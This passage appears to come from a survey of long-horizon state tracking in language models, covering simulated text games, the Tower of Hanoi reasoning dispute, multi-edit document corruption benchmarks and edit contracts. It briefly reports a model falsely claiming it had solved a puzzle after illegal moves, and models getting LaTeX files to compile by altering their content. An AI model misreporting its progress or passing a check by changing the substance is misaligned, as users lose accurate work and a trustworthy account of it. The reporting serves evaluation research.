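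consistency ratio = success of replayed actions / ordinary success in the real game

GPT-4o, for example, solved 58.0% of ALFWorld tasks in the real game, and its actions from the simulated game solved 57.4% when replayed, which gives a ratio of 0.99. These are the ratios across seven agents:

| Simulator | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
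| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The TextWorld figures suggest that most mismatches there were harmless. If every mismatch ruined a run, a simulator with an exact match of 70.6% would get only about 3% of ten-step runs right.

WebShop does worst because a simulator has no access to the products the real shop lists for a search. When Li and colleagues started the simulated runs with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

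A low ratio can result from a simulation that is too hard or too easy. In WebShop, GPT-4o succeeded on 29.4% of tasks in the real shop but only 17.4% in the simulated one, and 16.5% of its simulated runs succeeded when replayed in the real shop. The simulation mostly prevented purchases that the agent would otherwise have made. In TextWorld, the simulation was too easy: GPT-4o-mini solved every task in it, but only 69% of those runs succeeded when replayed in the real game. The survey by Li and colleagues describes the ratio as the share of successful simulated runs that also succeed in reality. That is a different quantity, which could be as high as 95% for GPT-4o in WebShop.

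Weaker agents generally had lower ratios. They make odd moves that are rare in the training data, which came from GPT-4o. In a smaller experiment on SciWorld, Li and colleagues trained one simulator on runs by GPT-4o alone and another on the same number of runs by four agents. GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, had a ratio of 0.49 with the first simulator and 0.81 with the second. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o-mini solved only about 13% of the tasks in the real game.

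The ratio can also exceed 1, as it did for GPT-4-turbo with one SciWorld simulator, because it compares total successes regardless of which tasks succeeded. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stricter pairwise version, which is the share of tasks solved in the real game that still succeed on replay. In WebShop, for example, the small model Qwen3-8B solved 29 of 200 tasks in the real shop, and 24 of its replayed runs succeeded, for an ordinary ratio of 0.83. Only ten of those 24 were among the original 29, so the pairwise ratio was 0.345.

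Some of that turnover may be due to the agent and not the simulator. A slight change in wording can make a weak agent act differently even when all the facts are right. Running the agent in the real shop with reworded pages would show how much of the loss comes from wording alone.

### Matching the text, the facts or the next action

By 2026, researchers disagreed about what a simulator should get right. Suppose the correct state is "The mug is on the countertop and the apple is in the fridge." A correct paraphrase of that sentence fails exact match. A simulator that swaps the two places would still get a perfect word-overlap score, because its answer contains the same words.

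*MEMWM* (2026) makes this argument with a similar example and proposes comparing facts instead. Its measure, Structured State Fidelity, turns the predicted text and the true text into lists of facts, such as which object is on which surface. The score combines the share of predicted facts that are true with the share of true facts that the simulator predicted. If the full description also states that the mug is clean and the fridge is closed, the swapped version has two of four facts right and scores 50%. For WebShop, the measure compares fields such as product numbers, prices and options.

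This comes closest to fidelity as the term is used for boards and grids. However, someone has to decide which facts count, and a program has to extract them. For ALFWorld, that program is a small language model, which can make mistakes.

*MEMWM* also gives the simulator a memory of rules, earlier states and facts that it tends to get wrong. Training with this memory gave the best score in all nine combinations of three models and three environments. The gains were largest in WebShop, where a one-billion-parameter model went from 0.46 with reinforcement learning alone to 0.64. The paper's headline improvement of 206% is less informative because it comes from ALFWorld, where Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.286 after ordinary training, while the one-billion-parameter model scored 0.815. That low starting point probably reflects the particular training run, since Li and colleagues trained the same 7B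 model to more than 99% exact match on that game, though with more data and the hidden description.

Huang and colleagues argue that a predicted state should lead an agent to the same decision as the real state would. To compare measures of predicted states, they made two versions of a true state, one missing irrelevant content and the other missing the object that the agent needed for its next action. A useful measure should score the second version lower.

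| Measure | Irrelevant content removed | Needed object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Agent picks the same action | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Behaviour consistency | 0.76 | 0.10 |

Word overlap gave the harmful deletion a better score because it removed less text. GPT-4o made the same mistake, but its input did not include the next action, so it had no direct information about which object mattered.

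The behaviour consistency score uses a separate language model, the reference agent, whose weights stay fixed. Let p_real be the average probability per token that this agent gives to the recorded next action after reading the real state, and p_pred the same after reading the predicted state. The reward is

R = −|ln p_pred − ln p_real|

R is zero if the two probabilities are equal and negative otherwise. For training, Huang and colleagues convert it to exp(R), the smaller probability divided by the larger. If the action has a probability of 0.8 given the real page and 0.2 given the predicted page, the score is 0.25. Reversing the numbers gives the same score, so a simulator also loses credit if its page makes the right choice more obvious than the real page does.

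One TextWorld run shows why this can be more useful than comparing text. The agent had to take a lettuce from a fridge and put it on the stove. The simulator trained with this reward put a bell pepper beside the lettuce instead of a bag of chips, which made no difference to the task. The simulator trained only on text got the earlier steps right, but its rooms no longer connected properly. After the agent walked south from the kitchen, the simulator at first blocked it from going back north, and the agent then wandered between the two rooms until it ran out of steps.

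The reward can miss errors that matter later, because it depends only on the next recorded action. If a simulator omits the milk from a fridge's contents just before the agent leaves the room, the reward may not change, even if the agent needs the milk later. The result also depends on the reference agent, because the reward doesn't penalize a simulator for errors in details that the agent overlooks.

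Huang and colleagues started from simulators like those of Li and colleagues and trained them further with this reward. The pairwise ratio rose in 13 of 16 comparisons and stayed the same in the other three. The individual gains are small when counted in tasks. For example, the rise from 0.345 to 0.483 for Qwen3-8B in WebShop means 14 of 29 tasks instead of 10. The consistent direction is more convincing, though the 16 comparisons involve only four newly trained simulators.

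The clearest benefit of the additional training was that simulators overstated weak agents' abilities less. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, solved none of 200 TextWorld tasks in the real game. It appeared to solve 85 in the simulator trained only on text, and 19 after the additional training. The simulators' text usually improved too, with exact match rising in three of four cases, including from 64.7% to 73.1% for one TextWorld simulator.

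*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) compares states by meaning. An embedding model turns the predicted and real texts into vectors, and a prediction counts as correct if the vectors are close enough. This method accepts paraphrases but may miss small deletions that matter. In the test by Huang and colleagues, another embedding-based measure gave a score of 0.97 to states that lacked the needed object.

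An agent still performed much better after training to predict the meaning of the next state than after training to reproduce its exact text. A 7B agent solved 13.0% of ALFWorld tasks before either kind of training, 32.6% after training on meaning, and 2.8% after training on exact text. However, the exact-text training included no written reasoning, which may have damaged the agent's ability to plan.

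Training the simulator for behaviour rather than only on text has so far made little difference to planning a single step ahead. Huang and colleagues let GPT-4o try up to five actions in a simulated WebShop before choosing one in the real shop. Its success rate rose from 19.0% to 26.0% with the simulator trained only on text, and to 26.5% with the one trained for behaviour, a difference of one task in 200 between the two simulators.

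## Tower of Hanoi and other procedures carried out over many steps

Tower of Hanoi mostly tests how long a language model can keep applying a known procedure before it loses track of the state, because the rules fit in a sentence and models can recite the solution. Unlike simulating a text game, it doesn't require knowing how taps, stoves and fridges behave. In 2025 the puzzle became the main example in a dispute about whether language models can reason.

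### The puzzle and its solution

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start stacked by size on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time from the top of one peg to another, never onto a smaller disk, until the whole stack is on the third peg.

The solution is recursive. To move n disks, move the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, move the largest to the third peg, then move the smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

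M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. Here are the states for three disks, with the top disk of each peg written last:

```
           Peg 1      Peg 2    Peg 3
Start      [3, 2, 1]  []       []
Disk 1     [3, 2]     []       [1]
Disk 2     [3]        [2]      [1]
Disk 1     [3]        [2, 1]   []
Disk 3     []         [2, 1]   [3]
Disk 1     [1]        [2]      [3]
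Disk 2     [1]        []       [3, 2]
Disk 1     []         []       [3, 2, 1]
```

A simpler rule produces the same moves. Every other move takes disk 1 to the next peg, always in the same direction. Each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't involve disk 1. A solver can therefore find each move from the previous move and the current state, if it has the state right.

### The Illusion of Thinking

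In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that reason in writing on Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles of adjustable size. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In checker jumping, a row holds n red checkers, an empty cell and n blue checkers. The two colors must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one opposing checker, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

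Each model returned a list of moves, which a program replayed, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Hanoi with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more disks their accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left.

*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of one such failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model, was given a seven-disk puzzle, which takes at least 127 moves to solve. It started correctly but made an illegal move at move 23. More invalid moves followed, and at move 63 its output said that all the disks were on the target peg.

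Shojaee and colleagues then put the recursive algorithm for Hanoi into the prompt, and the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. This is less surprising if the models already knew the algorithm, so the researchers repeated the test with checker jumping, which is less familiar. Supplying an algorithm didn't help there either, but that algorithm is a search that tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so the models still had to do most of the work of finding a solution. Only the Hanoi result is good evidence that the models have difficulty carrying out the steps.

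*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presents the findings as evidence that even reasoning models can't reliably solve kinds of problems they weren't trained on.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that long solutions exceed the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes more than 64,000 tokens. In one replication, a model broke off, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks when they revised their paper.

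The objection doesn't explain the failures at eight to ten disks. Lawsen concedes that these came well before the token limit and suggests that the models stopped early. Stopping early would leave a correct but incomplete list. But the lists that Shojaee and colleagues checked typically contained a wrong move about 100 moves into the ten-disk solution and 40 to 50 moves into the 255-move eight-disk solution.

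*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks upward. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, which suggests that they were still tracking the state but no longer following a plan.

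Lawsen was right that some of the river crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, and Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve these cases. They have since dropped them, and they point out that models mostly failed from three pairs upward, even though three pairs can cross in only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable crossings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This crossing is long but simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over a pair at a time. That takes 197 trips and always keeps each actor with their agent. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of trips work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

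Lawsen also asked for a program instead of a list of moves. In a few trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and two other models nearly always wrote a short function that solves Hanoi with 15 disks. This is good evidence that they knew the algorithm, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out, because the computer that runs the function keeps track of the state. Shojaee and colleagues reject tools because they want to measure what a model can do by itself, though a program is the better choice for someone who only needs the puzzle solved.

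### A steady error rate can look like a collapse

The sudden drop in accuracy as disks are added is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. By the compounding formula, a model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time would solve the puzzle 86% of the time with five disks, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) found abrupt drops in performance across nine puzzles, including Hanoi, with models as recent as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They expect genuine algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually as puzzles grow, so they take an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching. This doesn't follow for Hanoi, where they themselves use the compounding formula to predict a sharp collapse.

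A steady error rate doesn't explain all the results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The shortest twelve-disk solution begins with the entire ten-disk solution, so the model failed on moves it had made correctly with ten disks.

### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues argue that people in the dispute confuse planning with execution. Their running-total task gives the model both the plan (which words to add at each turn) and the knowledge (the number for each word). If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57.

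To measure how much a model can do in a single turn, they searched for the largest number of words at which it still gave the right total at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. Both models would look almost perfect on a ten-step test. These 2025 results don't carry over to Hanoi, where the state is more than one number. Newer models also have limits on running totals, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol fell to chance on StateBench when the inputs became long enough.

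Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers, even over many turns. When they had to add given numbers to a running total, accuracy declined slowly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Remembering and updating the total was therefore the weak part.

### Self-conditioning

When models had to answer immediately, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, got the total wrong within 15 turns in half of its runs, although it almost never failed on the first turn. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which could be due to either the growing length of the conversation or the model's own earlier mistakes.

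The researchers separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by inserting false answers into the record. When every earlier answer was correct, any decline in accuracy by turn 100 had to come from length. Inserting errors into a record of the same length lowered accuracy further, and the researchers call this additional decline the self-conditioning effect.

A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and after a record full of mistakes, another mistake is a probable continuation. The Qwen3 models may have avoided the effect when they reasoned before each answer because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, or because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the task right rather than to continue the text.

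Written reasoning alone doesn't prevent self-conditioning. Gemma 3 models still showed the effect when the record contained worked steps with errors. Asking models to recheck the previous total had mixed results, because the checks used up the available context and sometimes introduced new mistakes. Showing a model only the last few turns worked better, and the latest total still contained everything needed for the next step.

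### A million moves, one call at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the short record to its extreme. Their system completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. A program handles each move as follows:

1. It gives the model the rule about disk 1, the previous move and the current state, but no earlier history.
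2. The model writes the next move and the complete new state.
3. The program discards an answer if it is longer than 750 tokens, has the wrong format, or doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.
4. The program collects answers until one is three votes ahead of every other, then passes that state to the next call.

Each call starts fresh, so earlier errors can't accumulate in the record. The model's error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. But one wrong state would still ruin every move after it, and at around one error per 1,000 moves, a run without voting would contain about a thousand errors.

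Voting helps because a wrong answer has to beat the right one repeatedly. Suppose that a sample is right with probability p, that samples are independent, and that all wrong samples agree with each other, which is the worst case. The chance that the wrong answer is the first to lead by k votes is

(1 − p)ᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, this is 0.01³ / (0.99³ + 0.01³), or about one in 970,000. The table shows the expected number of wrong moves in the 20-disk puzzle.

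| Accuracy of one sample | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,486 | 107 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 1,049 | 1.1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

If each call is 99.9% accurate and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the whole run has a 99.9% chance of being perfect. At 99% accuracy, each additional vote of lead divides the expected number of errors by about 99, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. A lead of three requires at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total.

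Voting on single moves also takes much less computation than voting on long sequences of moves. If each call produced 100 moves, a model with 99% accuracy per move would get all 100 right only 37% of the time, and the program would need many more samples to find a winner.

### When samples repeat the same mistake

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In two trial runs on 10,000 random moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice, which was consistent with this assumption. But in the full puzzle, the first two samples were both wrong more often than independent errors would predict. Rejecting long and malformed answers reduced these double errors but barely changed the overall error rate. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, often because the reasoning became confused early on and then repeated itself.

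The hardest case was move 10,241. The third peg held the disks [14, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2], with disk 2 on top. Some samples read the list from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. The correct answer needed 18 rounds to win. The program compared states as well as moves, which helped because some of the wrong samples wrote disk 13 at the beginning of the list and others at the end, so their votes were split.

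If the wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting lowers accuracy. When each sample is right 40% of the time, voting picks the right answer 23% of the time if the winner must lead by three votes, and only 2% of the time if it must lead by ten.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this problem in checker jumping. They gave the models a simple rule for choosing each move and asked for one move per call. In Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move, so voting would work. In checker jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time when each side had 12 or more checkers, and so did GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort with 15.

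The models usually chose the right move in checker jumping and then wrote the new row incorrectly. o4-mini tended to leave out one red checker from a long run, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Tower of Hanoi disks have different numbers, which probably makes them easier to copy. Most errors in that puzzle were in choosing the move. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they did not test this.

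Their remedy, called LEAD, gives the model a little more context. When samples disagree, LEAD has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current state and the one before, and counts every prediction for the disputed move as a vote. Working through the preceding moves correctly seems to help the model, just as earlier errors in its context hurt its accuracy. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started at that move, but 100% of the time when it started two moves earlier.

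With 12 checkers a side, o4-mini solved 16% of puzzles with ordinary voting and 56% with LEAD. With 13 a side, ordinary voting failed and LEAD solved 76%. GPT-5.2 with LEAD solved 80% with 17 a side, which takes 323 moves. This reliability takes many tokens. For a 195-move solution with 13 checkers a side, o4-mini used about seven million, or 36,000 per move.

### Exact values through 196 tool calls

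A model can also carry a state through a long procedure without this machinery. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (September 2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5. This standard function turns any text into a short fingerprint called a digest. The procedure took 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier results, and the model had to carry the exact intermediate values from call to call. Almost any slip produces a completely different digest, so the model is very unlikely to get the correct answer by luck.

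gpt-oss-120b returned the correct digest in most of the runs it completed. To succeed in even half of them, it would need to be about 99.65% accurate per call, if errors are independent. This excludes unfinished runs, so the share of all attempts that succeeded may be lower. Even so, the model uses only about 5.5 billion of its parameters for each token, and the strongest models of December 2026 are far more capable. The problem sizes at which models failed in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

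## Documents edited many times over

Most requests to edit a document, unlike moves in Tower of Hanoi, have no single correct result that a program could work out in advance. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) therefore pairs each edit with its inverse. A model that carries out both correctly ends up with the original document, so a program can compare the final document with the original without knowing what the edited version should look like.

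The DELEGATE-52 benchmark simulates a user who gives a model one editing job after another and never checks the results. It contains 310 sets of files from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, subtitles and weaving patterns. The main documents are real files from the web, 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Each comes with five to ten pairs of instructions, plus related files that the edits don't require.

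In the main test, a model receives all the files and one instruction, and writes out the changed documents in full. A new session with no record of the earlier ones then receives the result and the next instruction. An edit and its inverse make one round trip, and each run has ten round trips, or twenty edits.

### A ledger split by category and merged again

One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organization. One edit splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and its inverse merges the files again in order of date. With a made-up ledger of four entries, a correct split looks like this:

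```
Ledger                      Travel file                 Food file
1 Mar  Train   travel   40  1 Mar  Train   travel   40  2 Mar  Pizza   food   60
2 Mar  Pizza   food     60  4 Mar  Flight  travel  310  5 Mar  Snacks  food   25
4 Mar  Flight  travel  310
5 Mar  Snacks  food     25
```

Suppose the model writes 130 instead of 310 for the flight. In the next session, the model has only the two new files, so it copies 130 into the merged ledger, and comparing that ledger with the original reveals the error. If the model leaves out the snacks, the merged ledger has three entries, and every later edit starts from those three.

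A round trip can also hide a mistake. If the model puts the pizza in the travel file, the merge by date returns it to its place between the train and the flight, so the final ledger is correct even though the split was wrong. Conversely, if two entries had the same date, even a perfect merge could not recover their order. The benchmark's design rules therefore require split and merge instructions to include information about the order.

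For each field, Laban and colleagues wrote a parser, which turns a document into structured data, and a formula for comparing two parsed documents. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips for 20%. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does. The researchers tested each formula by deleting parts of a document. If K of its N parts were missing, the score could be no higher than 1 − K/N, so a ledger that had lost one of four entries could score at most 75%.

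General-purpose measures were poor substitutes for these parsers. Among documents of about the right length, Laban and colleagues found that even GPT 5.4's ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the parsers' scores. GPT 5.4 tended to overrate documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors.

### Scores after twenty edits

The table gives the average score, out of 100, for six of the 19 models.

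| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The 19 models averaged about 50 after 20 edits. A short test would not have predicted the final ranking, since GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten.

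Scores differed widely between fields. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. For Python code, 17 of the 19 models met this standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, repetitive and heavily structured documents were preserved better than ordinary prose. The average score also fell from 94.0 for edits that needed one kind of operation, such as sorting, to 82.6 for those that needed five.

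Scores fell more slowly than the compounding formula predicts. If every round trip preserved 94.3% of what it received, GPT 5.4 would have finished at 56 instead of 71.5. The same mixture effect as in Grid-Bench probably explains part of the difference, because some fields hardly degrade at all. Another reason is that most sets of files have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the later round trips repeat earlier ones.

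Models damage documents much less when they repeat the same edits than when the edits vary. Laban and colleagues had four models repeat a single pair of edits for all ten round trips, and the models' final scores were 20 to 24 points higher than with a mixture of edits. GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 instead of 66.9 on this smaller set of files. Repeated edits still caused new errors, and GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7 when the researchers extended the main test to 100 edits.

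The newest model tested, GPT 5.4, dates from March 2026, and no scores for later models seem to be public as of early December. The strongest current models would probably do better, since the version of GPT-4o tested, which scored 14.7, is only 16 months older than GPT 5.4.

### A few large failures

Individual documents mostly lose points in sudden drops, although the average score declines smoothly. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a single round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points. They attribute about 80% of the damage to these failures, and the share for individual models ranges from 81% to 97%. Within 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one critical failure, as did 50% of Claude 4.6 Opus's and 55% of GPT 5.4's.

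These failures are larger than the averages suggest. Gemini lost an average of 19.2 points per run to critical failures, but 62% of its runs had none, so the others must have lost about 50 points each. Smaller errors together took off only about three points per run. Gemini's final score of 80.9 therefore combines many nearly intact documents with a minority that lost about half their content. Checking the first few edits and finding no errors would give little assurance about the rest.

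Whether a user notices the damage depends partly on whether content has disappeared or changed. To separate the two, the researchers counted elements such as ledger entries before and after a round trip:

deletion = 1 − share of elements still present

corruption = share of elements still present − score

If a model returns a four-entry ledger with one entry missing and the result scores 60%, deletion accounts for 25 points of the loss and corruption of the remaining entries for the other 15. Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the damage done by GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage done by Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The stronger models' errors are harder to spot because a wrong amount in a ledger barely changes the document's length, while a missing section shortens it.

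If a model drops a real entry and invents a new one, the number of entries stays the same and the whole loss is counted as corruption, even though part of it is deletion. When the researchers labelled the failures by type, deletions made up between 28% and 43% of them for every model. Weak and strong models still differed in the same direction, but by much less than under the entry count.

### Longer documents, extra files and tools

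Laban and colleagues tested the effect of document length with GPT 5.4, using list-based documents from five fields, such as calendars and playlists. They shortened each document to several sizes and used the same edits at every size. After one round trip, the score was 97.3 for documents of 1,000 tokens and 90.1 for documents of 10,000. After ten round trips, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9.

Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered scores by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after twenty. This fivefold increase over ten times as many edits is slower than steady accumulation, although the researchers describe it as a snowballing effect. A test with only a few edits still greatly understates the harm from length and from irrelevant files. Removing irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two edits but by 6.3 points after twenty.

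Four GPT models' final scores were an average of six points lower when they worked with a basic set of tools, even though tools let a model change part of a document without rewriting all of it. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3, and GPT 4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4.

The choice of tools probably explains much of this. The models could read, delete or overwrite a file, or run a Python program, but they had no tool for replacing a single passage. GPT 5.4 made 45% of its edits with code alone, and GPT 4.1 made 10%. Otherwise, the models mostly wrote out complete files, as they had done without tools. Using tools also meant processing two to five times as much input. The result is evidence against this particular set of tools, and the researchers say the system was not optimized.

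### What a round trip can't measure

A model that returned every document unchanged would score 100. To check whether models did this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 single edits by whether the model had attempted them. It classified 94% as at least partly attempted. Even in round trips that scored below 20, 82% were classified this way, so most of the worst results came from failed attempts rather than refusals or empty answers. However, about 17% of edits were only partly attempted. A partial edit is usually easier to reverse than a complete one, so the published scores may be somewhat too high.

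The score covers two edits at once, so we can't tell from it which edit caused an error. An unclear instruction could also lower the score even when the model isn't at fault. The researchers tried to rule this out by testing all 2,125 pairs of edits on two models, then repairing or deleting pairs with faulty instructions. Most of Gemini's runs had no critical failure, which suggests that most of the remaining pairs are reversible.

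*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) avoids these problems by testing repairs with known answers. Each of its 400 tasks starts from a working program with one or two small faults added, such as `<` in place of `<=`, so a model that changes nothing fails. The smallest correct repair reverses the added faults, so how much else the model changed can be measured.

The most artificial feature of DELEGATE-52 is that nobody checks the document between edits. Microsoft's May 2026 clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test rather than a measure of overall ability. Microsoft says production systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and tools made for a particular field. This is plausible, but the clarification doesn't include data on how much these help.

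### Files that compile with the wrong text

Some checks are easy to automate. Scientists often write papers in LaTeX, a markup language that a program compiles into finished pages, and a broken file usually fails to compile. *TeXFix-Bench* (Venkateshmurthy, 2026) tested how well models repair documents and found that a file that compiles may still have lost part of its text.

Venkateshmurthy took working documents in LaTeX and two similar formats, added faults such as a missing brace, and asked seven models to return the complete repaired file. A program could then check whether the repaired file compiled and whether its text still matched the original. Of 28,129 repairs that compiled, between 13.6% and 18.5% materially altered the text.

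A LaTeX document loads packages, which supply extra commands, and deleting the line that loads a package breaks everything that depends on it. When DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to repair documents with this fault, the result compiled in 78% of cases but matched the original exactly in only 6%. Exact match is too strict a test here, because a harmless difference in spacing fails it. But some repairs did change the content, since models sometimes invented a substitute package or deleted the parts of the document that needed the missing one.

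The model whose repairs compiled least often preserved the text best in the repairs that did compile. This may partly be a selection effect, since a model that repairs only the easier files has fewer chances to damage the difficult ones. Even so, ranking models by compile rate can favor those that get a file to compile by changing its content.

### Replacing a few lines

A model can edit a file by writing a patch, which names the lines to change and gives their replacements. As with a state difference in a text game, the model doesn't rewrite the rest.

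*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) combines patches with automatic checks for scientific papers. A model may replace one block of up to 40 lines. A program then compiles the paper and checks that each citation exists in the bibliography or the previous version, and that each reported number appears in a log of the experiments. If any check fails, the program restores the last good version.

In Yang's example, a paper cites a source that doesn't exist. Two different edits each fix the citation and produce a document that compiles. Replacing the faulty line changes nothing else, but rewriting the whole block also changes "12 layers" to "16 layers" in the description of the paper's neural network.

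In Yang's paper, rewriting changed the number of layers in all 192 trials, while patches never did. Yang used scripts for both methods and wrote the rewriting script to make that change, so the result is not evidence about models. It only confirms that the checks work as designed.

A second experiment, in which Qwen3.7-plus wrote the patches, is more informative. The system accepted 75% of them. All the rejected patches were for two of the eight types of fault, where the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format doesn't allow. After Yang told the model to turn such lines into comments, which LaTeX ignores, the system accepted every patch.

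Yang notes that the share of accepted patches that fixed the fault fell from 94% to 85%. But the share of all faults fixed rose from 70% to 85%, because the system had been rejecting a quarter of the patches and no longer did. Of the 29 remaining failures, 24 were harmless because the model had turned the faulty command into a comment. The scoring program counted these faults as still present because their text was still in the file.

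The checks can miss errors. In one case, the model replaced an invented citation with a real one that belonged to a different claim, and the system accepted it. When PatchWrite gets no acceptable patch, it rewrites a larger section, which brings back the original risk. The test articles were very short. Yang is affiliated with Solus, the writing platform that uses PatchWrite.

### Edit contracts

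A small patch can still change the wrong thing, and a file may change while a model is working on it. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a paper to change its title. Meanwhile, a co-author revises a section of the same file. The agent then writes back the whole file as it first read it, with the new title, and so erases the co-author's revision. Checking that the paper compiles and has the right title doesn't reveal the loss.

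RevGuard, published in November 2026, requires each edit to satisfy a contract:

C = (v, R, W, A, B, P)

Here v is the version of the files that the agent read, R and W are the parts it may read and write, A is the set of files it may change, B is the maximum number of changed lines, and P is a list of passages that must stay exactly the same. For one title change, the contract allows two changed lines in one file and protects the author's name and two section labels. If the files have changed since version v, the agent must read them again before it can save.

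One language model writes the contract from the user's instruction, and a second may review it. An ordinary program then enforces the contract. The agent gets a preview of any violation and can repair its edit, but it can't loosen the contract once editing has started.

Chen and colleagues compared this system with simpler methods on 30 LaTeX tasks. Three small models did each task twice with each method. The researchers also planted faults, such as deleting a protected section, between the model's edit and the final save. The table leaves out a second version of the patch method, which performed similarly to the first.

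| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Plain patch | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch merged by Git | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract, no review | 161 of 180 | 0 |
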